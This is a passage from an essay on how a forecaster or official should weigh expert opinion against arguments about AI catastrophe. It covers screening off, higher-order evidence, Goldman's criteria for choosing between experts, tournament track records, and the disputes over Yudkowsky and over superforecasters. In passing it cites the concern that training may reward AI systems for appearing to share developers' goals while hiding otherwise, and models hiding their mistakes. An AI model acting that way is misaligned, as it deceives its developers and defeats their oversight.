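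*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to varying the level of effort directly. Its 272 experts on AI research, policy and governance compared business as usual with a future in which people adopt pragmatic mitigations. However, they considered catastrophes within five years, which need not be existential, and pragmatic mitigations over five years take far less effort than a treaty between the United States and China. A forecaster who wants the probability of success given an effort as large as that treaty still has to rely on individuals such as Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, who worked on the same scenario.

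## Deferring to a person and deferring to the reasons given

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt publish reasons along with their numbers, and so do many of the people who disagree with them. A forecaster can therefore judge the arguments herself instead of only deciding whom to trust. If she has heard all of an expert's reasons and can judge them as well as he can, she no longer needs to defer to him, and his opinion adds no further evidence. With AI risk she rarely meets either condition, so his opinion usually remains evidence even after she has read his arguments.

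Suppose an official asks two researchers the same question under the same effort condition. The pessimist puts the chance of success at 0.2. She argues that training rewards AI systems for appearing to share their developers' goals, and that developers cannot reliably tell whether the systems actually share them. The optimist puts the chance at 0.9. He argues, as Shah does, that developers will notice such problems and fix them. The official understands both arguments in outline but couldn't have come up with either.

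### The case for ignoring the speaker

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a listener called Arthur. Barry, a famous geologist, makes a surprising claim about rocks without explaining it, and Arthur thinks it is 90% likely to be true. Charles, a teenager with a long arrest record, makes an equally surprising claim, and Arthur gives it a 10% chance. David then supports a claim about physics with a detailed argument and references, and Arthur gives it 90%, while Ernie argues badly for another claim and Arthur gives it 10%. So far, a good reputation and a good argument seem to have the same effect on Arthur's estimates.

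The difference appears when Arthur learns more. If Barry and Charles present equally good and full technical cases, Barry's fame gives him at best a slight advantage. If David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, David's claim is still far more plausible than Ernie's. Once Arthur fully knows a speaker's argument, he has little to learn from the speaker's reputation, but he can still learn a lot from the argument if he knows only the reputation.

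Probability theory can express this asymmetry. Suppose a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time while it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If she learns that the sprinkler is running, she should raise this to 90%. The fact that it is night then gives her no further evidence, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. The sprinkler therefore screens off the night. In general, a fact A screens off a fact B from a claim when learning B gives no further evidence about the claim to someone who already knows A.

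Yudkowsky's argument has three premises:

1. The truth of a claim influences what experts believe only through the evidence and arguments for it.
2. The listener has heard the expert's whole argument, including whatever he took from other authorities.
3. The listener knows enough to assess the argument.

It follows that P(claim | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim | argument). If the official met these conditions for both researchers, it would not affect her probability if the pessimist had a Nobel Prize and the optimist had never finished school.

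The first premise can hold even if the optimist's salary also influences what he believes. That influence only makes his belief a worse guide to the truth, so the official has even less reason to consult it once she has his argument. Screening off fails when the truth influences the expert's belief in some way the listener can't see, for example through test results he never mentions.

The other two premises are much harder to satisfy, as Yudkowsky recognised. A listener who hears a speaker's evidence still can't tell what the speaker missed, and a good authority is less likely to have missed counterevidence. Judging a step in an argument may also take intuitions that come only from decades of experience. One early commenter added that speakers rarely give full technical cases to audiences who can follow them, and that the arguments people present are often a small part of what convinced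 them. Yudkowsky agreed, but still thought that people tend to trust authority too much when they can partly evaluate the arguments. He made an exception for global warming. So many observations bear on it, he wrote, that someone who tries to check them herself will do even worse than someone who tries to choose the right authority.

Another commenter, writing seventeen years later, thought that many people now make the opposite mistake. Popular cranks explain themselves better than most experts do, and their audiences overestimate how much they understand. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and someone who evaluates only part of the argument may miss it. The official could easily make this mistake with either researcher.

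### The case for ignoring the evidence

One reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that by rearranging its words he could argue just as plausibly that authority screens off evidence. In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) argued against a similar thesis, that a person's judgement screens off the evidence behind it. He illustrated screening off with a detective who looks for fingerprints because they would show that the suspect was at the scene. If she already knows that he was there, she learns nothing more about his guilt by finding his fingerprints or failing to find them.

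Weatherson stated the thesis for a person's own judgements. If a rational person examines some evidence and concludes that a claim is true, others could treat her conclusion as evidence for the claim, so it seems that she could too. But she based the conclusion on her original evidence, so counting both looks like double counting, and she can't ignore the original evidence. The thesis resolves the conflict by letting that evidence count only through her judgement. Weatherson noted that the reverse thesis, that evidence screens off judgements, resolves it equally well.

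If we extend the thesis to other people's judgements, it implies that the official should not read the arguments at all. Once she knows that a competent researcher weighed the evidence and arrived at 0.2, the evidence should make no further difference to her estimate. Patients often accept a radiologist's diagnosis in this way, without asking to see the scan.

One of Weatherson's objections concerns Helen, a doctor who has been on duty for twelve hours. Doctors are usually too cautious by that point in a shift. Helen isn't, but she has no reason to think she is an exception. She concludes that a patient should probably get a certain drug, although it could harm him and further tests would settle the matter. If her judgement replaced the medical evidence, she should correct it for excessive caution and prescribe the drug without the tests, which Weatherson considers terrible medical practice.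 A defender of the thesis could reply that a small correction for caution would not justify giving anyone a dangerous drug, so the example isn't decisive.

His second objection is stronger. If a judgement replaces the evidence behind it, the person's only evidence is now the fact that she made that judgement. Considering this fact leads her to a second judgement, which should replace the first, then a third that replaces the second, and so on, until she has no evidence. A defender could stop the regress by saying that a judgement is rational only if the person would still hold it after learning that she had made it. Weatherson replies with the example of a baseball forecaster who knows she is slightly overconfident. By his formula, when she feels 80% sure she ought to be about 78% sure. The formula leaves only credences of 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged, so the defender's rule would absurdly forbid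 her from being 80% or 78% confident that a strong home team will win.

These objections don't rule out the weaker and more useful claim that a competent person's judgement may be the best available summary of the evidence for someone who can't interpret it. The patient is right to accept the diagnosis because he can't read the scan, but a second radiologist would still want to see the scan.

### Counting both

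Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the evidence and people's judgements of it both count. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture. Her proof is correct and she is rightly almost certain of it, but one colleague after another examines it independently and declares it unsound. By the end, it would be unreasonable for her to remain as confident. Even the first colleague's verdict should lower her confidence a little, because if she could ignore one verdict, she could ignore each of the others in turn.

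The colleagues' verdicts are what Kelly calls higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about whether someone has assessed her other evidence correctly. Similarly, someone who does a calculation while drunk or tired has reason to trust the answer less, even if she made no mistake. But the mathematician still has her proof, which is extremely strong evidence, and one colleague's error does not cancel it. Kelly calls the view that both kinds of evidence count the Total Evidence View.

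Kelly thinks neither kind of evidence always counts for more. Strong evidence about the question can outweigh a few opinions, but enough independent opinions can outweigh almost any evidence. The arguments about AI catastrophe are much weaker than a mathematical proof, because they depend on how future systems will behave and a careful reader may be only moderately confident in each step. Other people's opinions therefore count for more here than in mathematics. But his point about large numbers holds only if people reach their views independently, and AI researchers have read many of the same essays and talked to one another. Even 1,580 survey responses should therefore not make the official ignore the arguments.

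### How much an endorsement adds

Kelly also compares opinions to litmus paper. A chemist treats red litmus paper as evidence of acid because it reliably indicates acid, and she can treat a weather forecaster's opinion as evidence of rain for the same reason. The comparison suggests a way to calculate how strongly an expert's endorsement supports a claim.

Suppose the optimist's argument is initially as likely to be sound (with true premises and no faulty steps) as unsound. An expert is three times as likely to endorse a sound argument as an unsound one. The official also checks the argument herself, and a sound argument is twice as likely to pass her check. Assume that the endorsement and the check are independent given whether the argument is sound, so the expert and the official don't tend to miss the same flaws. If the argument passes her check and the expert endorses it, she can multiply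 the initial odds of 1 by 2 for the check and by 3 for the endorsement. This gives odds of 6, which is a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86.

| What the official knows | Her check is weak (ratio of 2) | Her check is strong (ratio of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The expert endorses the argument | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The argument passes her check | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.98 |

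The endorsement adds 19 percentage points after a weak check but only 3 after a strong one. How far the argument screens off the endorsement therefore depends on how well the listener can check the argument. Yudkowsky's Arthur can follow every step, so he is close to the right-hand column (strong check), while most officials and funders are close to the left-hand one (weak check).

In both columns, the endorsement triples the odds that the argument is sound, so even the strong check doesn't completely screen it off. After the strong check, the endorsement cuts the chance that the argument is unsound from about 4.8% to 1.6%. The official could ignore this difference for most purposes, but it would matter if she needed to know whether a risk was 5% or 2%. The check would screen off the endorsement completely only if the check were perfect or the endorsement reflected nothing that the check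 had missed.

If the expert and the official tend to overlook the same flaws, the endorsement adds less evidence. Suppose that once the argument has passed the official's weak check, the expert is only 1.5 times as likely to endorse it if it is sound as if it is flawed. The check and the endorsement together then give odds of 3 to 1 that the argument is sound, or a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.86.

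A failed check can also matter less than it seems to. Suppose 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones would pass the official's weak check, which gives the ratio of 2. Then 20% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones would fail it, so a failure divides the odds by three and cancels the expert's endorsement. An official who thinks she has found a flaw in an argument the expert endorses should return to a probability of 0.5 in this example, because she may well be the one who is mistaken.

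These figures are probabilities that the argument is sound, and an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Suppose the official would put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 0.9 if the optimist's argument were sound and at 0.5 if it were not. After the weak check, she puts that chance at 0.77, and the endorsement raises it to 0.84. After the strong check, the endorsement raises it only from 0.88 to 0.89.

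### Experts who know more and experts who reason better

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two grounds for deferring to someone. A database expert has more information than the listener, while an analyst expert is better at judging what the information supports. Many experts are both, but asking for their reasons helps in different ways with each kind of expertise.

Suppose the pessimist works at an AI company and has seen tests of unreleased models. If she publishes the results, anyone able to interpret them can use them directly, and her opinion loses much of its value as evidence. The optimist might have no private information but be unusually good at weighing what everyone knows. Even if he published his reasons, the official would still lack his skill. The official should ask the pessimist for the facts and the optimist for his judgment of them.

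Sometimes the listener knows something that the expert doesn't. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says that a listener who completely defers to an expert's judgement should believe what she expects the expert would believe if he also had her extra evidence. For example, someone who has secretly been seeding the clouds should not simply adopt a forecaster's chance of rain, because the forecaster doesn't know about the seeding. If P′ gives the expert's credences, H is the claim and X is the listener's extra evidence, her credence in H should be P′(H | X), the expert's credence in H given X, rather than P′(H).

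For example, the official may have read a confidential report that a leading company's safety measures failed badly. The optimist, who hasn't seen it, says 0.9, but he has said that such a failure would lower his estimate to 0.6. If she trusts his judgement completely, she should use 0.6. To do this she needs to know how his forecast depends on particular facts, and most published estimates of AI risk don't include that information.

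Complete deference runs into another problem when the expert is modest about her own judgment. Suppose the official is sure that one of the two researchers is the better judge of AI risk, but doesn't know which. She decides to adopt all of the pessimist's opinions on the supposition that the pessimist is the better judge. But the pessimist is only 80% sure of being the better judge. So when the official supposes this, she must be both certain of it, because she is supposing it, and only 80% sure of it, because that is the pessimist's opinion. A weaker kind of deference avoids the contradiction. The official can prefer to base a decision on the pessimist's credences rather than her own, without adopting every one of them.

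### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers also disagree about what a person should do with her own reasons when she accepts an expert's word. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, held that a legitimate authority's instruction replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief, arguing that an authority's belief replaces the listener's own reasons for and against the claim rather than adding to them. On this view, if the official regarded the pessimist as an authority, she would adopt 0.2 and set aside her own assessment of the arguments.

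Jennifer Lackey argues that an expert is better understood as an adviser, whose opinion the listener weighs along with everything else she knows. One of her reasons is that the authority model fails when experts widely disagree. If the pessimist's 0.2 and the optimist's 0.9 each replaced the official's own reasons, she would have no basis for choosing between them. She would also be unable to notice if a real authority said something absurd.

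Suppose the official wants to know whether a certain safety technique works, and beforehand thinks yes and no equally likely. The expert answers such questions correctly 90% of the time and the official 60% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. If she replaces her answer with his, she should always be 90% confident in it. If she counts both answers, she should be about 93% confident when they agree and 86% confident in his answer when they disagree. She accepts his answer either way, but counting both answers gives her a more informative probability.

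The best defence of the authority model is that people overestimate their own judgement. If the official wrongly believed she was right 95% of the time, she would overrule the expert whenever they disagreed and be right only 60% of the time. Someone with no idea how good her own judgement is might do better to follow the rule "believe the expert". But a forecaster combining several experts' views has no single authority to obey. She has to treat them as advisers and recognise how weak her own check on them is.

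### When the reasons are not enough

How much the official should rely on a speaker depends on why she can't judge his reasons herself. Sometimes the argument is too difficult for her. If her check is no more likely to pass a sound argument than an unsound one, its likelihood ratio is 1, and only the expert's endorsement should move her. One self-described layperson on the forum LessWrong concluded that he should suspect any argument about AI risk that had failed to convince people who reason better than he does, since it might contain flaws he couldn't see. Another user thought he was underestimating himself, because laypeople can often spot a silly argument from someone who knows far more than they do. This second user remembered someone claiming that human-level AI is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which concern the performance of algorithms averaged over all possible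 problems. A machine can do well on the problems it actually faces without beating that average. So even the official's weak check may catch the worst arguments on either side.

But she should also consider how easily bad arguments convince her. If she finds 90% of sound arguments and 80% of unsound ones convincing, being convinced by an argument multiplies the odds that it is sound by only about 1.1. Someone who has often believed clever arguments and regretted it may have good reason to ignore the next one, even if she can't find a flaw in it.

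Speakers may also choose their reasons to persuade. Suppose the pessimist has read ten independent studies, each of which has a 60% chance of being alarming if the danger is high and a 40% chance if it is low. If she picks three at random and all three are alarming, they multiply the odds of high danger by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. Starting from 50%, the official should move to 77%. But suppose the pessimist always presents three alarming studies if she can find them. She can find at least three 99% of the time if the danger is high and 83% of the time if it is low. The same three studies then multiply the odds by only about 1.2, and the official should move to 54%. The official could check all three studies and find no mistakes, because the bias comes from the studies the pessimist left out.

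This kind of selection can happen without anyone intending it, because alarming arguments may spread further or counterarguments may not exist yet. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the early case for a "fast take-off", a sudden leap from modest AI to vastly superhuman AI, had significant gaps. In the early to mid-2000s, its proponents had not yet addressed many possible arguments for slower progress. When other people later published such arguments, some readers became much more sympathetic to a slow take-off. A reader in 2005 could have followed every step of the published case and still been overconfident in a fast take-off. The official can partly correct for this by asking the pessimist for the best evidence against her own view and asking the optimist what the pessimist left out.

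A researcher who has watched hundreds of models in training may have a well-founded sense of which problems will go away and which will get worse, without being able to explain it. Her opinion is then evidence even to someone who has mastered everything she has written. But people usually acquire reliable intuitions by finding out whether their judgements were right, which a researcher can do for the behaviour of models but not for existential catastrophes. The official should therefore give more weight to the pessimist's instinct that a model is hiding its mistakes than to her instinct that humanity has a 20% chance of survival. Track records, where they exist, can show how reliable such instincts are.

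The hardest case is a disagreement that remains after both sides have shared all their reasons. Suppose the optimist and the pessimist each belong to a camp of equally capable researchers, and both camps have studied both arguments. Because the arguments have opposite conclusions, at least one camp has accepted an unsound argument after examining it carefully. If the camps are the same size and one of the arguments is sound, half of these researchers chose the right one. An official who checks arguments no better than they do should expect her own choice to be about as reliable as a coin toss, however convincing she finds the argument she picks. She should give her own verdict more weight only if she has reason to think she is a better judge than they are, such as expertise in a subject that neither camp knows well.

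She can't solve the problem by deferring fully to both sides either. She might plan to adopt the pessimist's number if she hears only from the pessimist, the optimist's if she hears only from him, and a weighted average if she hears from both. *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* shows that no consistent set of probabilities lets her follow all three rules while thinking that the two might disagree, even though each rule sounds reasonable.

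The contradiction is easiest to see if the researchers choose from a limited list of numbers. Suppose 0.9 is the highest number either might give. If the official learns that the pessimist has given 0.9, she adopts it. If she then hears from the optimist, she will average 0.9 with his number, which is at most 0.9. Her present credence has to equal the average of the credences she expects to have later, so she must be certain that he will also say 0.9. The same reasoning applies if she hears from the optimist first, so whenever either says 0.9, both do. Repeating the argument for each lower number on the list shows that the two can never disagree.

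The official therefore has to give up at least one of the rules. She already knows that researchers disagree widely, so she should give up the rule of adopting the first number she hears. If she has heard only the pessimist's 0.2, her own probability should usually be somewhat higher, because she can expect other capable people to give higher numbers.

### Whether exchanging reasons improves forecasts

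Experiments on questions with known answers suggest that seeing other people's reasons helps. In the 1990s the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright asked people to make forecasts and then revise them. Before revising, some saw other participants' reasons, some saw only the group's average forecasts, and some saw nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less readily, but their accuracy improved the most because their changes tended to be in the right direction. We would expect this if people can partly check arguments. Someone who was already right can see from the reasons that she should keep her forecast, when the average alone would have pulled her towards the middle.

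Later research by the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament funded by the US government, supports the same conclusion. It assigned some forecasters to work alone and others to teams that discussed their reasoning, and the teams were more accurate. Team members also encouraged one another and shared news and other information, so discussing reasons may not explain all of the difference.

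The months of discussion in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, by contrast, hardly narrowed the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. The discussion may still have been useful, because people can improve their forecasts without agreeing. The successful experiments used questions that people could answer fairly soon, and often one participant had facts that another lacked. Exchanging reasons works well when it passes on such facts. The dispute over AI catastrophe depends more on how to interpret facts that both sides already know, so the official should expect less from exchanging reasons there. Structured collaborations between the two sides can at least show where they disagree.

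### Deference that feels like understanding

All of this assumes that the official knows whether she is responding to an argument or to the person who made it, but often she won't. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concerns forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive. It suggests that only a small fraction of the people who report such forecasts have put in the effort to form an independent impression, and that their views may all come from the same ten or so people. A commenter on the post said that even people who try to respond only to technical reasons are often deceiving themselves. They hear that AI is a certain number of years away for certain technical reasons and think the reasons changed their minds, when they have unconsciously used them as an excuse to defer to the speaker.

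The post's author, replying to another comment, said that being persuaded by an argument doesn't count as deference. This is right as a definition, but it doesn't answer the objection that people can't easily tell why they find an argument convincing. The speaker's reputation may be part of the reason.

The official can estimate how much the argument itself moved her by imagining that someone else had made it. Suppose the pessimist's argument lowered her credence in success from 0.7 to 0.4, but she thinks the same argument posted online by an unknown student would have lowered it only to 0.6. On that estimate, the argument accounts for about a third of the change, and her trust in the pessimist accounts for the rest. That trust may be entirely justified. But if she records 0.4 as her independent impression and later averages it with the pessimist's figure, she will count the pessimist's opinion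 twice.

A person's reputation can also lead others to believe the opposite of what he says. Another commenter noted that when Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI methods, says that they cannot lead to human-level AI, people worried about AI may take this as a sign that it is coming even sooner. His opinion would be evidence for the opposite only if he were wrong more often than chance, and disliking his conclusions is no reason to think he is.

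People can do harm by hiding that they are deferring to someone. In a LessWrong debate about how to "defer gracefully", one AI safety researcher regretted how he had explained his choice of research topic in about 2016. He had given a long technical justification, when the main reason was that Yudkowsky worked on the topic and it seemed interesting. He thought many people had similarly followed Yudkowsky into technical research and neglected the task of convincing the world not to build dangerous AI. Because they presented the strategy as their own conclusion, it looked like a consensus, and critics had no particular person's reasoning to challenge. He argued that people can't avoid deferring, since nobody can become an expert on every important question, but they can say when they defer and to whom.

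A critic replied that people planning careers in AI risk could have studied Yudkowsky's strategy themselves, and that he himself had thought parts of it were mistaken at the time. The researcher answered that becoming an expert on even one of these questions could take a whole career, and that he had often urged newcomers to defer less. The critic's argument is stronger when specialists defer on the central questions of their own field, but the researcher's advice is more realistic for an official with many other duties.

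Another participant worried that people who say only "I believe this because Alice does" will stop giving arguments that others can test. He suggested they say what really caused their belief and then give the best argument they know. A forecaster collecting estimates can ask for the same two things. If the optimist says he reached 0.9 mainly because two colleagues he admires hold that view, she should ask those colleagues.

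## How much weight a person or group deserves

Once the official has traced each opinion to the people who formed it, she has to decide how much weight each person or group deserves. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert herself. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and past track records. He thought track records might be the best of these. Nobody can score forecasts of AI catastrophe in time, so the official has to work out what she can learn from the other evidence.

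### Arguments and knowledge of the debate

Goldman thought a novice who can't check experts' premises could still learn something by watching them argue. If a pessimist about AI rebuts every point an optimist makes, and the optimist never rebuts any of the pessimist's, the novice can infer that the pessimist knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman warned that quick, polished answers are poor signs of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too.

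Knowing more about AI risk is weaker evidence of being right than knowing more about medicine. Patients can see whether a doctor's treatments work, but nobody has shown that people who know more arguments about AI risk forecast catastrophe better. Winning a one-sided debate should therefore raise a person's or group's weight only modestly.

Goldman also distinguished a field's primary questions from its secondary ones. Whether humanity will avoid catastrophe is a primary question. Secondary questions concern what evidence and arguments exist and what leading researchers think of them. The official can test an expert's knowledge of these without knowing who is right about the primary question. She can ask the optimist to state the pessimist's case, then ask the pessimist whether the account is accurate.

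People on both sides might fail this test. A former employee of the forecasting site Metaculus reported that professional forecasters often knew almost nothing about the arguments that AI might be an existential risk. An admirer of Yudkowsky's early work complained that he didn't seem to understand other people's positions well, and advised listening to his criticisms of those positions without deferring to his judgment. These are only individual impressions, but the official can check them by asking the people concerned.

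### Credentials and interests

Goldman treated credentials as a kind of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts consider fundamental. Credentials are most useful when the people awarding them have proven expertise. A surgeon's certificate is useful because it was granted by surgeons whose own patients did well. No one who awards doctorates in machine learning has a proven record of forecasting existential catastrophes.

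A credential can justify extra weight on part of a forecast. A machine-learning researcher may deserve extra weight on whether developers can detect hidden goals, but not on whether two governments will keep a treaty. Anyone combining forecasts should also check what a label such as "AI expert" means. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the 2022 tournament who was more worried about AI than most, noticed nobody with substantial machine-learning expertise among the experts he dealt with. He met only a small fraction of the participants, but he thought the organisers had chosen experts mainly for their respectable publications on some catastrophic risk.

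Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cited a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An employee of an AI company may own shares in it, while a safety organisation may depend on donors who think the risk is high. Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance* asks what to do when all the experts may have biases or interests, and suggests that this is usually the case. The official can't solve this problem by looking for an expert with no stake.

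Someone combining expert views can ask how much more likely each person would be to make a statement if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a company's staff would call its model safe 95% of the time if it was safe and 80% of the time if it wasn't. Their assurance would multiply the odds of safety by only about 1.2. Calling the model unsafe would divide those odds by four, because they would do so 5% of the time if it was safe and 20% of the time if it wasn't. An admission against interest can therefore deserve much more weight than a reassurance from the same people.

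A bias shared by a whole field is harder to correct, because colleagues will confirm one another's conclusions. Goldman gave the example of researchers who habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders to win funding. AI safety and commercial AI research could both have this problem, in opposite directions.

### Track records

A novice can check some expert claims after the event. Goldman's example was the prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Only experts can make that prediction now, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether they were right. Someone who repeatedly makes such predictions correctly must know something that others don't.

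The official would learn little about existential risk from this method even if she could wait until 2100. If humanity survives until then, the result will favour the 2022 tournament's median superforecaster (99.6%) over its median AI expert (97%) by a ratio of only about 1.03. Survival would count heavily against someone who had given it a 5% chance, but she would learn this only after the decisions that depended on the forecast had been made.

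Forecasts of smaller events are the only practical substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more.

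| AI progress that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

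On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and this time the experts were further off. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

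More importantly for the official, people's accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-run risks, so their short-run record in this tournament doesn't justify giving either the optimists or the pessimists more weight.

The results do bear on how much to trust each group about the speed of AI progress. If the four AI outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would fit them about 65 times as well as the superforecasters'. But faster progress than anyone expected probably explains all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. The typical ratio on a single question, about 3, is a more sensible measure of the experts' advantage.

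That advantage doesn't settle the disagreement about catastrophe. After the tournament, the institute asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of avoiding extinction from AI fell only from about 99.6% to 99%. Most superforecasters could therefore accept that they had underestimated AI progress and still be more optimistic than the experts.

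The missing correlation also doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless for long-run forecasting. Only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI. Optimists and pessimists often gave similar answers to short-run questions, and a result that both sides expected can't show which side is right about catastrophe.

Forecasters who ignore rare disasters can also look good on a short record. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. There is a 55% chance that none will happen in 30 years, and in that case a forecaster who said 0% every year will look better than one who correctly said 2%. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

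Mizrahi takes a harsher view of experts in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that they are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. He cites evidence that, under uncertainty, experts' judgements are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance. The tournament results support only part of this. Experts didn't beat superforecasters on questions in their own fields, but both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The official therefore has good reason to prefer either group to a random sample of voters, but little reason to favour the same group on every question.

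### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

In June 2022, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about the level of AI risk any more than to other intelligent people who had spent a lot of time on the subject. Yudkowsky had recently published an essay that treated human extinction as virtually certain. Garfinkel gave six examples of what he saw as Yudkowsky's overconfidence and acknowledged that he had cherry-picked them.

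In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently expected his small team's AI to surpass humans by 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that would improve its own code and soon transform the world. In his scenario they would need little computing power, but enormous amounts of computing power and data have driven progress since then. Garfinkel also cited arguments for AI risk that he thought Yudkowsky had treated as more conclusive than they were.

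One critic compared the first two examples to quoting someone's old school essays. Yudkowsky had long ago disowned everything he wrote before 2002, and the 2001 forecast came with a warning that it was only a guess. The critic also thought anyone could compile an equally damaging list about any other leading figure. Garfinkel replied that few young people expect a technology to kill everyone within a decade and help found an organisation because of it. The old prediction also closely resembled Yudkowsky's present one. A disowned forecast is still part of someone's record, though someone who has clearly learned from a mistake is less likely to repeat it.

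Another AI researcher objected that Garfinkel's method favours people who rarely say anything bold, because they have no failed predictions to find, often because they had no original ideas to test. He thought that anyone who develops new ideas will have a mixed record, and that the best evidence for Yudkowsky was that the community around him had moved strongly towards his views over the previous decade. The objection to the method is a good one, but the community's shift is weaker evidence than it seems. If many people moved because Yudkowsky is persuasive or famous, they would have done so whether or not he was right.

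The same researcher suggested correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence as a separate step, before deciding how much weight to give him. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of success, but his record suggests that his log odds are usually twice as extreme as they should be. Halving them turns 5% into about 19%. The official could then give the 19% full weight, instead of giving the 5% half weight.

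A funder needs the numbers that such corrections produce. If there is a 99.99% chance that AI will kill everyone, work to prevent extinction from pandemics matters in only one case in 10,000, but if the chance is 50%, it matters in half of cases. Some participants thought the corrections mattered little for decisions, because a good thinker contributes mainly by identifying which ideas deserve attention. That may be true for a researcher choosing a topic. Participants also disagreed about what Yudkowsky's number was, and one guessed 95%.

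Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't properly supported his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, who had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel hadn't shown that the failed predictions offset these advantages. He also regretted not explaining that he had picked the first examples that came to mind, and said he would qualify or drop one of the disputed ones. But he still thought Yudkowsky had a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Garfinkel's examples are a good reason to moderate Yudkowsky's probabilities, but a much weaker reason to ignore his arguments or assume that the truth lies in the opposite direction.

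### The dispute over superforecasters

The researcher Thomas Larsen has argued that superforecasters' views on AI risk should barely change anyone's mind. He would defer to people who have a good record on the specific subject, belong to a profession that strongly selects for being right about it, consistently make sound arguments, or are honest and much more intelligent than he is. He thinks superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI. They have repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks, and those he has spoken to seemed sensible but knew little about the technology. They tended to argue that new technologies rarely cause extinction, whereas he thinks superintelligent AI would be more like a new, more intelligent species than an ordinary technology.

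Others in the discussion agreed, including a professional forecaster with a comparable record. One compared the problem to chess, where nobody would ask a superforecaster for the best move when a chess expert is available. It is unclear whether long-term AI forecasting is more like chess or more like the geopolitical questions on which superforecasters have proved accurate.

A defender replied that an AI forecast also depends on regulation and on how quickly people adopt the technology, and that no one has a verified record on all of these together. He would start from the superforecasters' estimate and move towards that of the people who had predicted AI progress better, but he wanted to see how far their success justified moving. He also thought Larsen's argument was partly circular, because Larsen used his own opinions about AI to dismiss people who disagreed with them. Larsen accepted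 that he was relying on his own opinions, but thought it legitimate to trust people less when their arguments seem wrong.

The tournament results support Larsen on the speed of AI progress, but not his conclusion that superforecasters should hardly count. Superforecasters were as accurate as the experts overall. And people who predicted benchmark scores well haven't shown they can predict how governments will respond to a dangerous technology. The official could give superforecasters low weight on what AI systems will be able to do and more weight on how institutions will behave. If they give only one overall figure, she has to choose a weight between those two.

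### No neutral standpoint

Larsen's reply raises a problem from Elga's paper on disagreement. Elga imagined two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about abortion. Ann might try to judge Beth's reliability by her views on related matters, such as whether humans have souls or how important rights are in ethics. But they disagree about those too, so Ann will think Beth is wrong about most of them. If Ann sets aside every disputed matter, she has too little left to judge Beth by. Elga concluded that Ann need not regard Beth as an equal, even if people who regard each other as equals should give each other's opinions equal weight.

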